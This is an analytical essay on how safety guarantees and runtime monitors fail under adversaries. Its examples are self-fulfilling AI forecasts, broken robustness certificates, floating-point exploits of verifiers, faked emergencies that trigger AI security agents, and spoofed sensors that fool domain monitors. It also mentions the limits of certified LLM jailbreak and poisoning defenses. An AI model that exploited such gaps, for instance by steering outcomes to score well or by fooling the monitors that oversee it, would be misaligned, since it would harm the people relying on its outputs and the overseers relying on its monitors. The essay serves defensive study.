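A system that only makes forecasts can also gain from changing what it forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI announces the probability p of a run on a bank. Readers react by withdrawing their money or leaving it there, so the actual probability becomes

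f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

If a forecaster announces 10%, 60% or 90%, the actual probability equals the announced one. An accurate forecaster could choose any of the three, with very different results for the bank.

Designers usually reward forecasters with a proper scoring rule, under which an honest forecast has the best expected score. This holds only if the forecast does not affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

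Under the common quadratic rule, the expected score is 0.82 for announcing 10% or 90%, and 0.52 for announcing 60%. Forecasts score better when the outcome is nearly certain, as with the lopsided coin. Announcing 100% has the highest expected score, 0.89, and makes the actual probability of a run 94.6%. A forecaster that maximized its score would therefore announce that a bank run was certain, and would probably cause one.

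Oesterheld and colleagues looked for scoring rules that prevent this. With two possible outcomes and a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect them, some rules bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to a self-fulfilling one. These rules are impractical because they must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. They also favor either the highest or the lowest of the self-fulfilling forecasts.

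With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength. In simulations with five outcomes and the quadratic rule, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the actual probabilities averaged 0.10. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) describes a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but its model has two outcomes and includes audits.

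Another approach is to retrain the forecaster repeatedly on the latest outcomes, as with the biased coin. Because each round treats those outcomes as fixed, the forecaster has no incentive to favor one self-fulfilling forecast over another, and the starting point determines which one it reaches. The newspaper's forecasts fall toward 10% if they start at 50%, but rise toward 90% if they start at 70%. In the second case, the bank probably fails, even though nothing in the training rewarded a run. To avoid this, the newspaper would have to know the turning point, 60%, which depends on how its readers respond.

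## Adversaries who act outside the assumed threat model

Readers who withdraw their savings after a forecast of a bank run aren't trying to make the forecaster fail. An adversary does want a system to fail, so a guarantee against adversaries takes a different form:

for every w in W, the property holds

Here W is the threat model, the set of actions the guarantee covers. The property holds for every action in W, regardless of how likely it is.

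A failure rate measured under ordinary conditions doesn't limit how often a system fails when an adversary chooses the inputs. Suppose a classifier mislabels one in 10,000 ordinary photos. Someone with a copy of the classifier can test photos in private until it mislabels one, which takes about 10,000 attempts on average, and then submit that photo every time. The failure rate is then 100%, even though the classifier hasn't changed and the original figure was accurate.

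### Certified robustness

Changes too small for people to notice can alter the label an image classifier gives. Certified robustness is a proof that no change smaller than a radius r will alter the label for a given image. Here, W is the set of all changes smaller than r, and the property is that the label stays the same.

The meaning of the radius r depends on how one measures a change. A photo in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1 that give the red, green and blue values of each pixel. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (November 2026) uses radii of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.25 in ℓ2.

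One common method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image and chooses the label that the classifier gives most often. If that label wins at least a share p of the copies and the runner-up at most a share q, the certified ℓ2 radius is

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.25, a split of 90% to 10% gives a radius of 0.32, and a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.58. A small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't overturn a large majority.

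Inside W, such certificates seem to hold. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) attacked a smoothed classifier and found that its measured robustness exceeded the certified level in every test, by up to 30 percentage points. Because the attacks were fixed in advance, this result is consistent with the proof but adds little to it.

### Larger changes that still look natural

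An attacker facing a certificate can make a change larger than its radius r. For example, lowering every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 photo by 0.05 dims it but leaves it looking almost the same. The ℓ2 size of this change is 0.05 × √3072 ≈ 2.8, eleven times the radius of 0.25.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, used large, smooth changes to make certified classifiers mislabel images and still issue certificates for the wrong labels. In one example, a classifier labeled a black swan as a "hook". On CIFAR-10 at noise level σ = 0.25, the average certified radius was 0.30 for the original images and 0.35 for the altered ones. On ImageNet, however, the altered images had clearly smaller radii than the originals at the two higher noise levels.

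All of these certificates were correct. The altered swan photo had the wrong label, but its certificate guaranteed only that no small change to the photo would change that label. The original photo's certificate did not cover the altered photo, which lay outside the certified radius.

In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that users are likely to misread such certificates as proof that nobody has tampered with an image. A classifier that gave every image the same label would certify all of them, including tampered ones. Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can show attackers where to search, and recommend giving certificates only to trusted users.

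They accept that a certificate improves security even if it doesn't cover everything, but fear that a company with a "guarantee" will neglect its other protections. How much a certificate helps depends on how well W matches what attackers can do, and the choice of norm alone can make a large difference. An ℓ2 radius of 0.25 covers an equal change to all 3,072 numbers only if each moves by less than 0.25/√3072 ≈ 0.0045. That is about one brightness step out of 255, while the target for ℓ∞ certificates is eight steps.

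### Proofs about a different program

An attacker can also stay inside W and exploit a false assumption about the system itself. Verifiers usually model exact arithmetic, but computers round after each operation. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0, because the computer can't store 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it down to 2²⁴. The order of operations can also change the result.

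In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found images for which a verifier certified that no change within a given limit could alter the network's label. They then found changes within that limit that did alter the label when the network ran on ordinary software.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks with hidden behavior that depends on how the computer does its arithmetic. One network classified handwritten digits with 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Each of the eight verifiers they tested missed at least two of the four hidden behaviors. An attacker would have to supply the network, for example by publishing it for others to download.

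Szász and colleagues expect that any remedy will need strong assumptions about the computer that runs the network. If the computer always performs the same operations in the same order, a verifier can follow them exactly. Operators can control this condition, but they would have to recheck it after every software update.

Older evidence from conventional software shows where such assumptions tend to fail. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that keep copies of data on several servers and have machine-checked proofs of correctness. They found 16 bugs:

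| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

One system assumed that the network delivers every message exactly once, but sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. Another misread certain client requests, which let a client insert extra commands.

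Finding no protocol bugs is impressive, because the researchers searched for more than eight months and mature unverified systems have many such bugs. The proofs worked, and the failures came from the assumptions behind them. The connecting code and specifications were typically only a few hundred lines long, so developers can concentrate their tests there. The researchers' own testing tool detects 13 of the 16 bugs. The study covered only three research prototypes, so the proportions may differ in other systems.

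### What certificates cover now

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that the best tool settled 2,575 problems in the main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. The test problems included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But the networks in the benchmark for vision transformers, which use the architecture behind most current AI models, had at most 76,000 parameters. Its designers kept them small because such networks are hard to verify. The organizers also found, for the first time in the competition, that some counterexamples broke a property on one machine but not on another.

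Researchers have certified defenses for language models against particular kinds of attack. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) certifies a limit on what an attacker can achieve by altering a given number of training examples. This guarantee does not cover an attacker who leaves the training data alone and writes a malicious prompt instead.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) certifies a defense that runs several randomly altered copies of each prompt. The guarantee covers attacks that add a string of characters to a harmful request, and assumes the attacker can't adjust the string in response to those copies. A request that persuades the model in ordinary language needs no such string, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that handle images as well as text,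 concludes that certifying a whole model of this kind is still difficult.

### Forcing a system to stop

All these attackers want a system to act where its guarantee doesn't hold, but others want it to stop. If a system shuts down when it leaves its operating domain, anyone who can push it out of that domain can shut it down.

KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* reports that in July 2023, members of the group Safe Street Rebel immobilized driverless taxis in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on them. According to Gazetteer SF, the group argues that the cars draw investment away from public transit and film people on the street, while Waymo called the protests vandalism. Crowds can also immobilize the cars. ABC7's *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California* describes a night when three Waymo cars stalled in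 a San Francisco crowd and police had to clear the people away.

A guarantee that the car hits nobody still holds during such a protest, because a stationary car satisfies it. But the protest stops the service, and a company that also wanted to guarantee service would need a W that includes people who want its cars to stop. Stopping can also be unsafe, for example if the car blocks an ambulance.

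Luring a car into danger and immobilizing it call for opposite defenses, because a car that stops at the first sign of trouble is harder to lure but easier to immobilize. If engineers could prove that the car drives safely with a cone on its hood, protesters could no longer stop it that way, but the proof would have to show that the car can still detect everything it needs to.

### Permissions that widen in an emergency

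Companies are beginning to let AI agents respond to attacks on their networks, for example by cutting off a computer that appears to be infected. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) propose in *SecODD* to adapt the operational design domain to such agents. Their security operating domain lists which responses an agent may take, for which machines, at what times and with what kinds of data. In their example, an agent may isolate a test machine on its own but needs two approvals to isolate a service that customers use.

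The domain can widen in an emergency. The agent may temporarily isolate machines that are normally off limits if there are signs of severe ransomware and there is a fresh attestation, which is typically a signed statement that a machine is running approved software.

Attackers could exploit this rule by creating an emergency. An intruder who can't shut down an important server might imitate ransomware so that the agent shuts it down. Kang and colleagues note that attackers will target an agent's logs and safeguards, but the two failures they work through are accidents. In one, an agent sees many files being renamed on a server during a planned migration and isolates the server, which disrupts a service for customers. An intruder could cause the same disruption by renaming files, and the attestation might not help, because approved software would be reporting real events.

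Kang and colleagues would require, among other remedies, two independent signs of ransomware. If each sign appears falsely on 1% of days and the two are independent, both appear falsely on the same day about once in 27 years. But an intruder who can produce both signs can make them coincide on any day. The company therefore needs two signs that no single intruder could produce together, and past false-alarm rates don't show which signs those are.

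One proposed safeguard is to suspend the agent's authority after repeated false alarms about the same kind of critical machine. This limits the damage from accidents, but an intruder could cause false alarms until the company suspends the agent, and then attack.

### A larger W, or a game

Designers can respond by enlarging W, but this reduces performance. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists CIFAR-10 results for an earlier method, with changes measured in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the individual changes.

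| Radius (ℓ1) | Images labeled correctly with a certificate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.8% |
| 1.0 | 59.4% |
| 2.0 | 43.7% |
| 3.0 | 29.2% |

*CEAR* (2026) finds that more noise slows this decline but reduces performance elsewhere. Even a radius of 3 is small, because if all 3,072 numbers change equally, each can change by only a quarter of a brightness step. The slight dimming described earlier has an ℓ1 size of about 154, so a larger radius is not a realistic way to cover it.

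It may be better to define W by what can happen to a camera or a scene. One benchmark in the 2025 verification competition does this for camera movement, but only for movements of around a hundredth of a millimeter.

The other approach is to treat conditions as moves in a game and choose a rule by considering how an attacker would respond to it. Suppose a ransomware attack costs a company $1 million, or $200,000 if an agent isolates the server at once, and each false alarm costs $50,000. If attackers don't adapt to the rule, giving the agent emergency permission to isolate the server saves $800,000 per attack. But suppose the company suspends the permission after five false alarms. An intruder can cause five and then attack, which costs the company $1.25 million, compared with $1 million if it had never given the permission.

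If W includes this sequence and the company considers only the worst case, it should reject the permission. But causing false alarms is risky for the intruder. Suppose the company investigates each alarm, and each investigation has a 30% chance of finding the intruder and preventing the attack. The intruder gets through all five 17% of the time, and the company's expected loss is about $310,000. An intruder who attacks at once costs the company $200,000. Under these assumptions the permission is worthwhile, because both losses are far below $1 million.

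This conclusion depends on the 30% figure, which we can't estimate from past accidents because an intruder will try to make false alarms look like accidents. If the chance is only 5%, the expected loss from the same five alarms and attack is about $1 million, and the advantage disappears.

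## False sensor data about whether the system is inside its domain

An adversary can also leave conditions as they are and falsify the sensor data about them. This can defeat a runtime domain monitor, a program that uses sensor data to check whether a running system is inside its operating domain. The normal controller stays in charge if the result is "inside"; otherwise a simpler backup takes over, which might slow or stop a car, for example.

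*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a monitor for a car that parks itself. The monitor uses measurements of light, fog, rain and speed to calculate how much confidence the car's object detector deserves. Its densest fog category covers visibility below 60 m. If visibility is 50 m but the sensor reports 2,000 m, the monitor calculates confidence as if the day were clear.

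The proof requires the true condition e to be in the operating domain D, but a monitor can check only the reported condition ê. The guarantee therefore needs one more assumption:

if ê is in D, then e is in D

Past error rates can't support this assumption against an adversary, who chooses when the sensors are wrong.

### False "inside" and false "outside"

If false sensor data places the system inside its domain, the normal controller stays in charge where the safety guarantee doesn't apply. For example, people may step out at 12 m, which the guarantee doesn't cover, while the sensors report 20 m, which it does. The opposite error starts the backup unnecessarily, and the harm then depends on what the backup does. Simply stopping, for instance, isn't possible for an aircraft about to land.

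Terrain warning systems in aircraft can give false warnings or miss real dangers. They compare the aircraft's position with a map of the ground and tell the crew to pull up if the ground is too close. IATA, the airlines' trade association, lists both errors among the effects of interference with satellite navigation in its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026). If a warning is missing, the crew may fly into a hillside. A false warning may lead them to abandon a normal approach, and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has reported cases of pilots reacting to false warnings. Crews who get many false warnings may also start to ignore all warnings, including true ones.

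### Interference with satellite navigation

Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, and crews usually notice at once because their systems lose the aircraft's position. Spoofing replaces the signals with false ones that the receiver accepts as real, sometimes without any alert in the cockpit. IATA (2026) received 67% more reports of jamming in 2025 than in 2023, and 193% more reports of spoofing.

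Aviation Week's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) reports that EASA counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach, and that the true number may be 50 times the reported one. The count probably misses many cases, because crews can't report spoofing they haven't noticed.

Automatically recorded flight data avoid this problem for lost signals. In IATA's program, signal losses rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. These figures may miss successful spoofing, because a receiver that accepts a false signal hasn't lost its signal. IATA is developing a separate measure for spoofing.

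GPS disruptions are not rising everywhere. Latvia's air navigation service recorded 26 in 2022 and 1,276 in 2025, according to LETA's *GPS traucējumu skaits Latvijas gaisa telpā desmit mēnešos samazinājies par 27,7%* (2026). In the first ten months of 2026 it recorded 848, 27.7% fewer than in the same months of 2025.

EASA (2026) and EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, call interference with satellite navigation a threat to safety. Latvia's civil aviation agency says that the disruptions do not endanger flights because aircraft use several systems. The other systems help only once the crew or the software has recognized that the satellite position is wrong. The error can also outlast the interference. In IATA's data on about 370,000 flights, receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover.

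### False objects in front of a car

Lidar measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses, and an attacker can make it register an object that isn't there. In *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested a defense against this in a driving simulator. A false obstacle appeared 4 m ahead of the car in five-second bursts, one every 30 seconds. They counted the attack as successful if the car hit something or left the road within three seconds after a burst.

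With the defense, 11% of attacks succeeded. The car's overall success rate was 80% under attack and 85% in the ordinary test. This is encouraging, but the test covered only false obstacles, not attacks that hide real ones. Its measure of success also leaves out needless braking, the most direct effect of a false obstacle. A short time to collision is one of the three warning signs the defense uses, and a false obstacle produces it just as a real one does.

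Wasif and colleagues cite laboratory and field demonstrations of lidar spoofing and of printed patterns that mislead camera software. Their own experiment did not include camera attacks or real roads, so the 11% figure is weak evidence about either.

### How many false sensors a monitor can tolerate

If an attacker controls only some of the sensors, the others may be enough to work out the truth. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, found exactly when this is possible for linear systems without noise. Let

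x′ = Mx and y = Cx + a

Here x is the state, the list of quantities that describe the system, and x′ is the state one step later. M describes how the state changes, and C describes what the sensors measure. The attack a can add any amount to the readings y of up to s sensors. The attacker controls the same sensors throughout, but nobody else knows which ones.

A system is observable if its readings over time determine its state. The survey *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) gives a theorem for systems in which up to s sensors report false data. The true state can always be recovered if and only if the system remains observable after any 2s sensors are removed.

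The number is 2s and not s because s false sensors can make two different states indistinguishable if their true readings differ on only 2s sensors. If half of those 2s sensors match the first state and the other half match the second, either state could be the true one, with s false sensors in each case, and no calculation can determine which. This can't happen if every two states differ on more than 2s sensors, because two explanations with at most s false sensors each can account for differences on at most 2s.

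Suppose five sensors each measure the distance at which people step out. If any four are removed, the remaining one still measures it, so the theorem's guarantee holds with up to two false sensors. The median, or middle reading, is enough to find the true distance. In the table, the true distance is 12 m, and the car is inside its domain only when the distance is at least 15 m.

| False sensors | Readings in order (m) | Median (m) | Monitor's result |
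|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12 | Outside |
| 2 | 12, 12, 12, 20, 20 | 12 | Outside |
| 3 | 12, 12, 20, 20, 20 | 20 | Inside |

Sensors also make small errors when their data hasn't been falsified. If at most two sensors are false, the median always lies between the lowest and highest readings from the others. If those readings are off by at most 0.5 m, the median is too, and raising the minimum from 15 m to 15.5 m rules out a false "inside" result.

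Detecting an attack on sensors is easier than correcting for it. *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025) relies on the known result that an attack on up to k sensors is detectable if the system remains observable after any k are removed. For example, if five sensors measure the same quantity directly, an attack that falsifies four of them is detectable because their readings disagree with the fifth. But the disagreement shows only that something is wrong, so the safe response is to start the backup.

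Requiring more sensors to agree before the monitor reports "inside" makes it easier for an attacker to force a stop. Suppose the monitor reports "inside" only if at least k of the five readings are 15 m or more. An attacker then needs k false sensors to cause a false "inside", and 6 − k to cause a false "outside", which stops the car. With k = 3, equivalent to using the median, both attacks take three sensors. With k = 5, a false "inside" takes all five, but a false "outside" takes only one.

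### More sensors do not always help

Fawzi and colleagues prove that no system can tolerate false data from half or more of its sensors, and that for almost every choice of M and C, the system can tolerate any number of false sensors below half. However, real systems are often exceptions because many sensors don't respond to every part of the state.

Suppose a vehicle moves at a constant speed and has three position sensors and ten speedometers. It can tolerate only one false sensor, even though six would still be a minority of the 13, because only the position sensors reveal where it is. Adding ten more speedometers would not change this. Finding the number of false sensors a complicated system can tolerate is slow. The direct method may have to check every subset of the sensors, about a million subsets for 20 sensors and a trillion for 40.

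A monitor does not always need to know the whole state. If only a speed limit defines the vehicle's domain, the monitor can ignore position and work out the speed from any one of the 13 sensors' readings over time. It can then tolerate six false sensors.

Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, proves the corresponding theorem for monitors. Without noise, and if the system can reach the states that the attack would hide, a monitor can guarantee safety without needless interruptions only if the safety-relevant quantity remains observable after any 2s sensors are removed. If this condition fails, the monitor must sometimes miss a danger or interrupt a system that is well inside its limits.

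Al-Eryani tested false sensor data in a simulated mobile phone network whose software shifts load between six cells. The network could tolerate one false measurement channel, and the attack used two. A monitor that accepted the attacker's preferred explanation of the readings never started the backup, and the load deviated from its target by over 50 times the permitted amount. Another monitor started the backup as soon as any explanation that fit the readings put the load too close to the limit, and the deviation peaked at 58% of the permitted amount. An attacker who can push the load toward the limit can still force this monitor to start the backup at any time.

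### Sensors that share a weakness

The theorem is stated in terms of the number of sensors, but one attack may affect several at once. Suppose an aircraft takes the median of five positions: three from GPS receivers, one from radio beacons on the ground and one from an inertial system, which tracks the aircraft's own movements. One false satellite signal can make all three receivers report a false position, and the median will then be false too. For this attack, the receivers count as one sensor. If the aircraft first combines their positions into one and then takes the median of the three kinds, it can tolerate the failure of any one kind.

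Which sensors can fail together depends on the attack. A receiver that uses both GPS and Europe's Galileo satellites may detect false signals if only the GPS signals are false, but IATA cautions that such receivers may not help against jamming across the whole range of satellite frequencies. An inertial system is independent of satellites only if no software corrects it with satellite positions.

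Other aircraft systems also rely on GPS, including terrain warnings, the position the aircraft broadcasts to others, and the clock for text messages with controllers. Two of these systems may therefore agree only because both received the same false signal.

Sensors that an attacker can't reach are especially valuable. In Al-Eryani's network, phones supply some measurements, and counters inside the base stations supply others. With three trustworthy counters in the right places, the monitor could tolerate false data on all six phone channels. Good placement was hard to guess, since two counters in neighboring cells did better than two placed as far apart as possible. Al-Eryani also shows that a monitor that judges software agents only by their messages can't tolerate even one false channel, because it has no data source outside the adversary's reach.

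### Monitors that look for unusual input

Some monitors don't check a list of conditions but measure how much the input differs from the data that engineers used to train the system. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three kinds of monitor and tested them on a program that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

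- A domain monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the limits of a normal approach. In service, the position would come from a GPS-like sensor.
- An unusual-input monitor compared four properties of each image with the training images: brightness, color saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges.
- A model-error monitor looked for unusual values inside the neural network itself.

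Without monitors, the program made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. With all three monitors, uncaught errors fell to 10.5% of images. But the monitors also wrongly rejected 31.1% of the images, or 39% of those the program got right. Dario and colleagues consider this rate too high for safety-critical use.

These figures come from ordinary images, and an adversary can cause worse results. A mirror image of a runway photo has the same brightness, saturation, entropy and edges as the original, so the unusual-input monitor would accept both, even though the mirror image shows the runway in the wrong place. Dario and colleagues class adversarial images as a known source of errors within the usual data, and only the model-error monitor is meant to catch those errors. A false lidar obstacle that resembles a real car, or a false position on a normal flight path, also counts as usual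 data.

An adversary can exploit the same monitor to stop the system. When the researchers added the mildest of three levels of noise, the program was still right on 68% of images, but the unusual-input monitor rejected 99.8% of them. This rejection rate is acceptable if noise is rare, as Dario and colleagues argue, but an attacker could make noise common.

### A monitor with an operating domain of its own

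Engineers can also derive the operating domain from records of past conditions. In Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, each recorded condition xᵢ gives a new condition x a score αᵢ(x), which is 1 if the two are identical and falls toward 0 along a bell curve as they move apart. The combined score is

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

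and x is inside the domain if α(x) is at least a threshold ζ.

Suppose the records contain crosswinds of 10 and 12 knots, each bell curve has a standard deviation of 1 knot, and ζ is 0.5. At 11 knots, each record gives a score of 0.61, so the combined score is 1 − 0.39² ≈ 0.85 and the aircraft is inside the domain. At 14 knots, the combined score is 0.14, so the aircraft is outside it.

Christensen and colleagues chose a fixed formula over a neural network partly because a learned detector "would itself require another ODD". A learned monitor works only in conditions similar to its training data. To rely on it, engineers need a second monitor to check whether it is in those conditions. If that one is also learned, it needs a third, and so on.

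A rule that engineers can check without training data ends this regress. Dario and colleagues also note that simple rule-based domain monitors can be verified and certified. But the rule still depends on a measurement. If the crosswind is 14 knots and the sensor reports 11, Christensen and colleagues' formula wrongly puts the aircraft inside its domain. To prevent this, engineers need evidence about the sensor, such as how large its errors can be and who can interfere with it.

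The threshold has a similar limit. Christensen and colleagues used conformal prediction on held-out records to set ζ so that the rule wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of normal conditions. This works if new measurements come from the same source as the records. An attacker who falsifies measurements can make the rule wrongly exclude any share of normal conditions.

### Physical tests, authentication and cross-checks

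Physical-consistency tests check whether sensor readings are physically possible. EASA treats an impossible speed between two reported positions as a possible sign of spoofing. For example, an aircraft that appears to move 100 km in ten seconds would have to fly at 10 km/s. These tests need little computation and rarely raise false alarms, but they detect only abrupt changes. A false position that drifts from the true one at 1 m/s would pass, even though it would be off by 1.8 km after half an hour. Comparison with an independent inertial system would reveal the drift once the drift exceeded the inertial system's own error.

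Designers of systems that use several tests also have to decide how much each one counts. Wasif and colleagues combine their three warning signs into a risk score with a formula much like the one for α(x), but first multiply each sign by a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. With equal weights, one sign at its maximum gives a score of 0.33, and all three give 0.70. If the defense acted only above 0.5, even the strongest single sign could not trigger it. With a threshold of 0.3, one strong sign would be enough, but an attacker could then trigger the defense by faking just one.

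Authentication, usually by digital signature, confirms where data came from but not whether it is true. Signing satellite signals would make them much harder to forge but wouldn't stop jamming. Al-Eryani points out that if someone deliberately causes poor reception, a genuine phone will report it correctly, and the report will pass every signature check. The monitor then has true information about a condition that an adversary has changed, and the guarantee holds only if its threat model covers that change.

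Comparing readings from different kinds of sensors protects against more kinds of attack, as long as the sensors share no weakness. IATA advises crews to check their satellite position against radio beacons, inertial systems, visual landmarks and air traffic control. Air traffic control may not be an independent check, because aircraft broadcast their satellite position to controllers. Radar gives controllers a separate measurement, but those who rely on the broadcast see the same false position as the crew.

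## Models that remain valid when policy changes

Accurate sensors measure only current conditions. To show that a system will stay inside its operating domain, engineers also need a model of how conditions will respond to the system, and they usually have to estimate that model from data recorded under an earlier policy. Economists have studied this problem since the 1940s because governments want to know what a new policy will do before they adopt it.

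By the early 1970s, the main forecasting models of the US economy implied that permanently higher inflation would bring permanently lower unemployment. Suppose that unemployment, in percent, is in fact

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

While everyone expects 2% inflation, the data exactly fit the line unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation. On that line, raising inflation from 2% to 6% lowers unemployment from 5% to 3%. A government that tries this will succeed at first, but once people expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 5%. If the government then goes back to 2% inflation while people still expect 6%, unemployment rises to 7%.

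Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that this problem affects any model estimated from people's past decisions. People do what is best for them given the policy they expect, so a new policy changes how they decide, and the old relations in the data no longer hold. Economists call this the Lucas critique. In its formal version, the next state of the economy is

y′ = F(y, x, θ(λ), ε)

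where y is the current state, x is the policy variable (a tax rate, for example), λ describes the rule that sets x, θ describes how people behave and ε is chance. Forecasters compared policies by changing x and holding θ fixed. Lucas objected that θ depends on λ.

A new policy can also change how strongly people react to surprises. In Lucas's model of inflation, sellers who see their own price rise can't tell whether demand for their product has risen or all prices have. They attribute a share τ²/(σ² + τ²) of the surprise to their own product, where τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of the general price level. When the two variances are equal, the share is 0.5. If a new policy then makes σ² nine times as large, the share falls to 0.1, and surprise inflation has a fifth of its former effect.

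These errors can be large. Forecasts of how a tax credit affects investment assumed that companies treat any credit as permanent. Lucas considered a credit that typically lasts one year and returns after five, so companies hurry to invest while it is available. He calculated that switching this credit on has about 4.5 times the forecast effect, or somewhat less if investment takes time.

Lucas accepted that the models forecast well over short periods. Forecasters kept adjusting their estimates to recent errors, which works as long as policy stays much the same. But this accuracy is no evidence of what would happen under a different policy.

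### Autonomous relations

Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, had already illustrated the underlying problem with a car. On a flat, dry road, one can measure very accurately how the car's top speed depends on the position of the gas pedal. This relation is good enough for driving at a chosen speed, but it may fail as soon as any part of the car changes, while the laws of friction and thermodynamics still hold. Haavelmo called relations that hold through such changes autonomous, a term he credited to the economist Ragnar Frisch.

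A relation is more autonomous if it would hold under more changes to the rest of the system. Haavelmo distinguished autonomy from persistence, which also depends on which changes actually occur. The line 6 − 0.5 × inflation could persist for decades simply because no government tried a new policy, so its long record would not show that it was autonomous.

According to *On the Reception of Haavelmo's Econometric Thought* (Hoover, 2012), economists largely neglected the idea until Lucas, who credited Jacob Marschak, a later writer, and did not mention Haavelmo.

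Lucas thought economists could still predict the effects of a policy if the government followed a stable rule that people understood. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* took a practical step toward such predictions by letting the expectations in existing forecasting models respond to the simulated policy. If the government instead makes a series of unannounced decisions, nobody can predict how people will respond, because nobody can say what they will take the policy to be.

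### How much does the critique matter?

One early reply was that people's behavior changes slowly, so the old relations remain roughly right for a while. Lucas called this "both false and misleading". Some policies, such as a tax that the government announces as temporary, change behavior at once. Even if behavior changes slowly, the harm still comes later.

The economist Christopher Sims argued in the 1980s that governments rarely change their rules, and that most policy decisions are small variations within a pattern people already know, so people have little reason to change their expectations. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) likewise distinguishes a small policy change within a stable regime from a change that alters people's decision rules.

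In the unemployment example, suppose that inflation normally varies between 1.5% and 2.5%. If it is 2.4% in one quarter, people still expect 2%, and unemployment is 4.8%, just as the old data suggest. But if the central bank aims for 2.4% every quarter, people come to expect it and the benefit disappears. Sims's reply therefore applies to small changes only if they don't form a new pattern. It doesn't apply to the car that always yields to pedestrians, because they can come to expect that too.

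*Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) reviews studies that looked for the effect in data. Rudebusch (2005) found that the critique had only "a modest empirical importance" for models of monetary policy. Estrella and Fuhrer (2003) found that some models with forward-looking expectations were less stable across policy changes than older models without them, though they should have been more stable. But Lindé (2001) concluded that the usual test can't detect the problem in small samples, although Rudebusch thought this was unlikely to explain the stable results. Even a reliable test would cover only policy changes that have already happened.

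A successful policy can also hide the relation it depends on. If a central bank reacts to every boom so well that inflation stays at 2%, the data will show no link between inflation and unemployment, even though the link is as strong as ever. McLeay and Tenreyro (2020) explain the weakening of the measured link this way. Similarly, if a car always slows down enough near playgrounds, its logs may show no extra danger there.

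*How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) treats the critique as a problem of this kind. Suppose a deviation y develops as y′ = Ay + Bx and the controller responds with x = Fy. The data then follow y′ = (A + BF)y, so they can be used to estimate only the sum A + BF. With F = 0.4, this sum is 0.5 both when A = 0.9 and B = −1 and when A = 0.3 and B = 0.5, so no amount of data from this controller can distinguish the two cases. If an engineer then doubles F to 0.8, the sum falls to 0.1 in the first case and deviations shrink faster, but in the second it rises to 0.7 and they shrink more slowly.

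Grossman reports in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* that Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showed that the critique also applies to Lucas's own remedy. An economist who compares two permanent rules assumes that people expect each to last. But if the government can replace one rule, sensible people will allow for the chance that it will replace the next one too.

### Interventions and correlations

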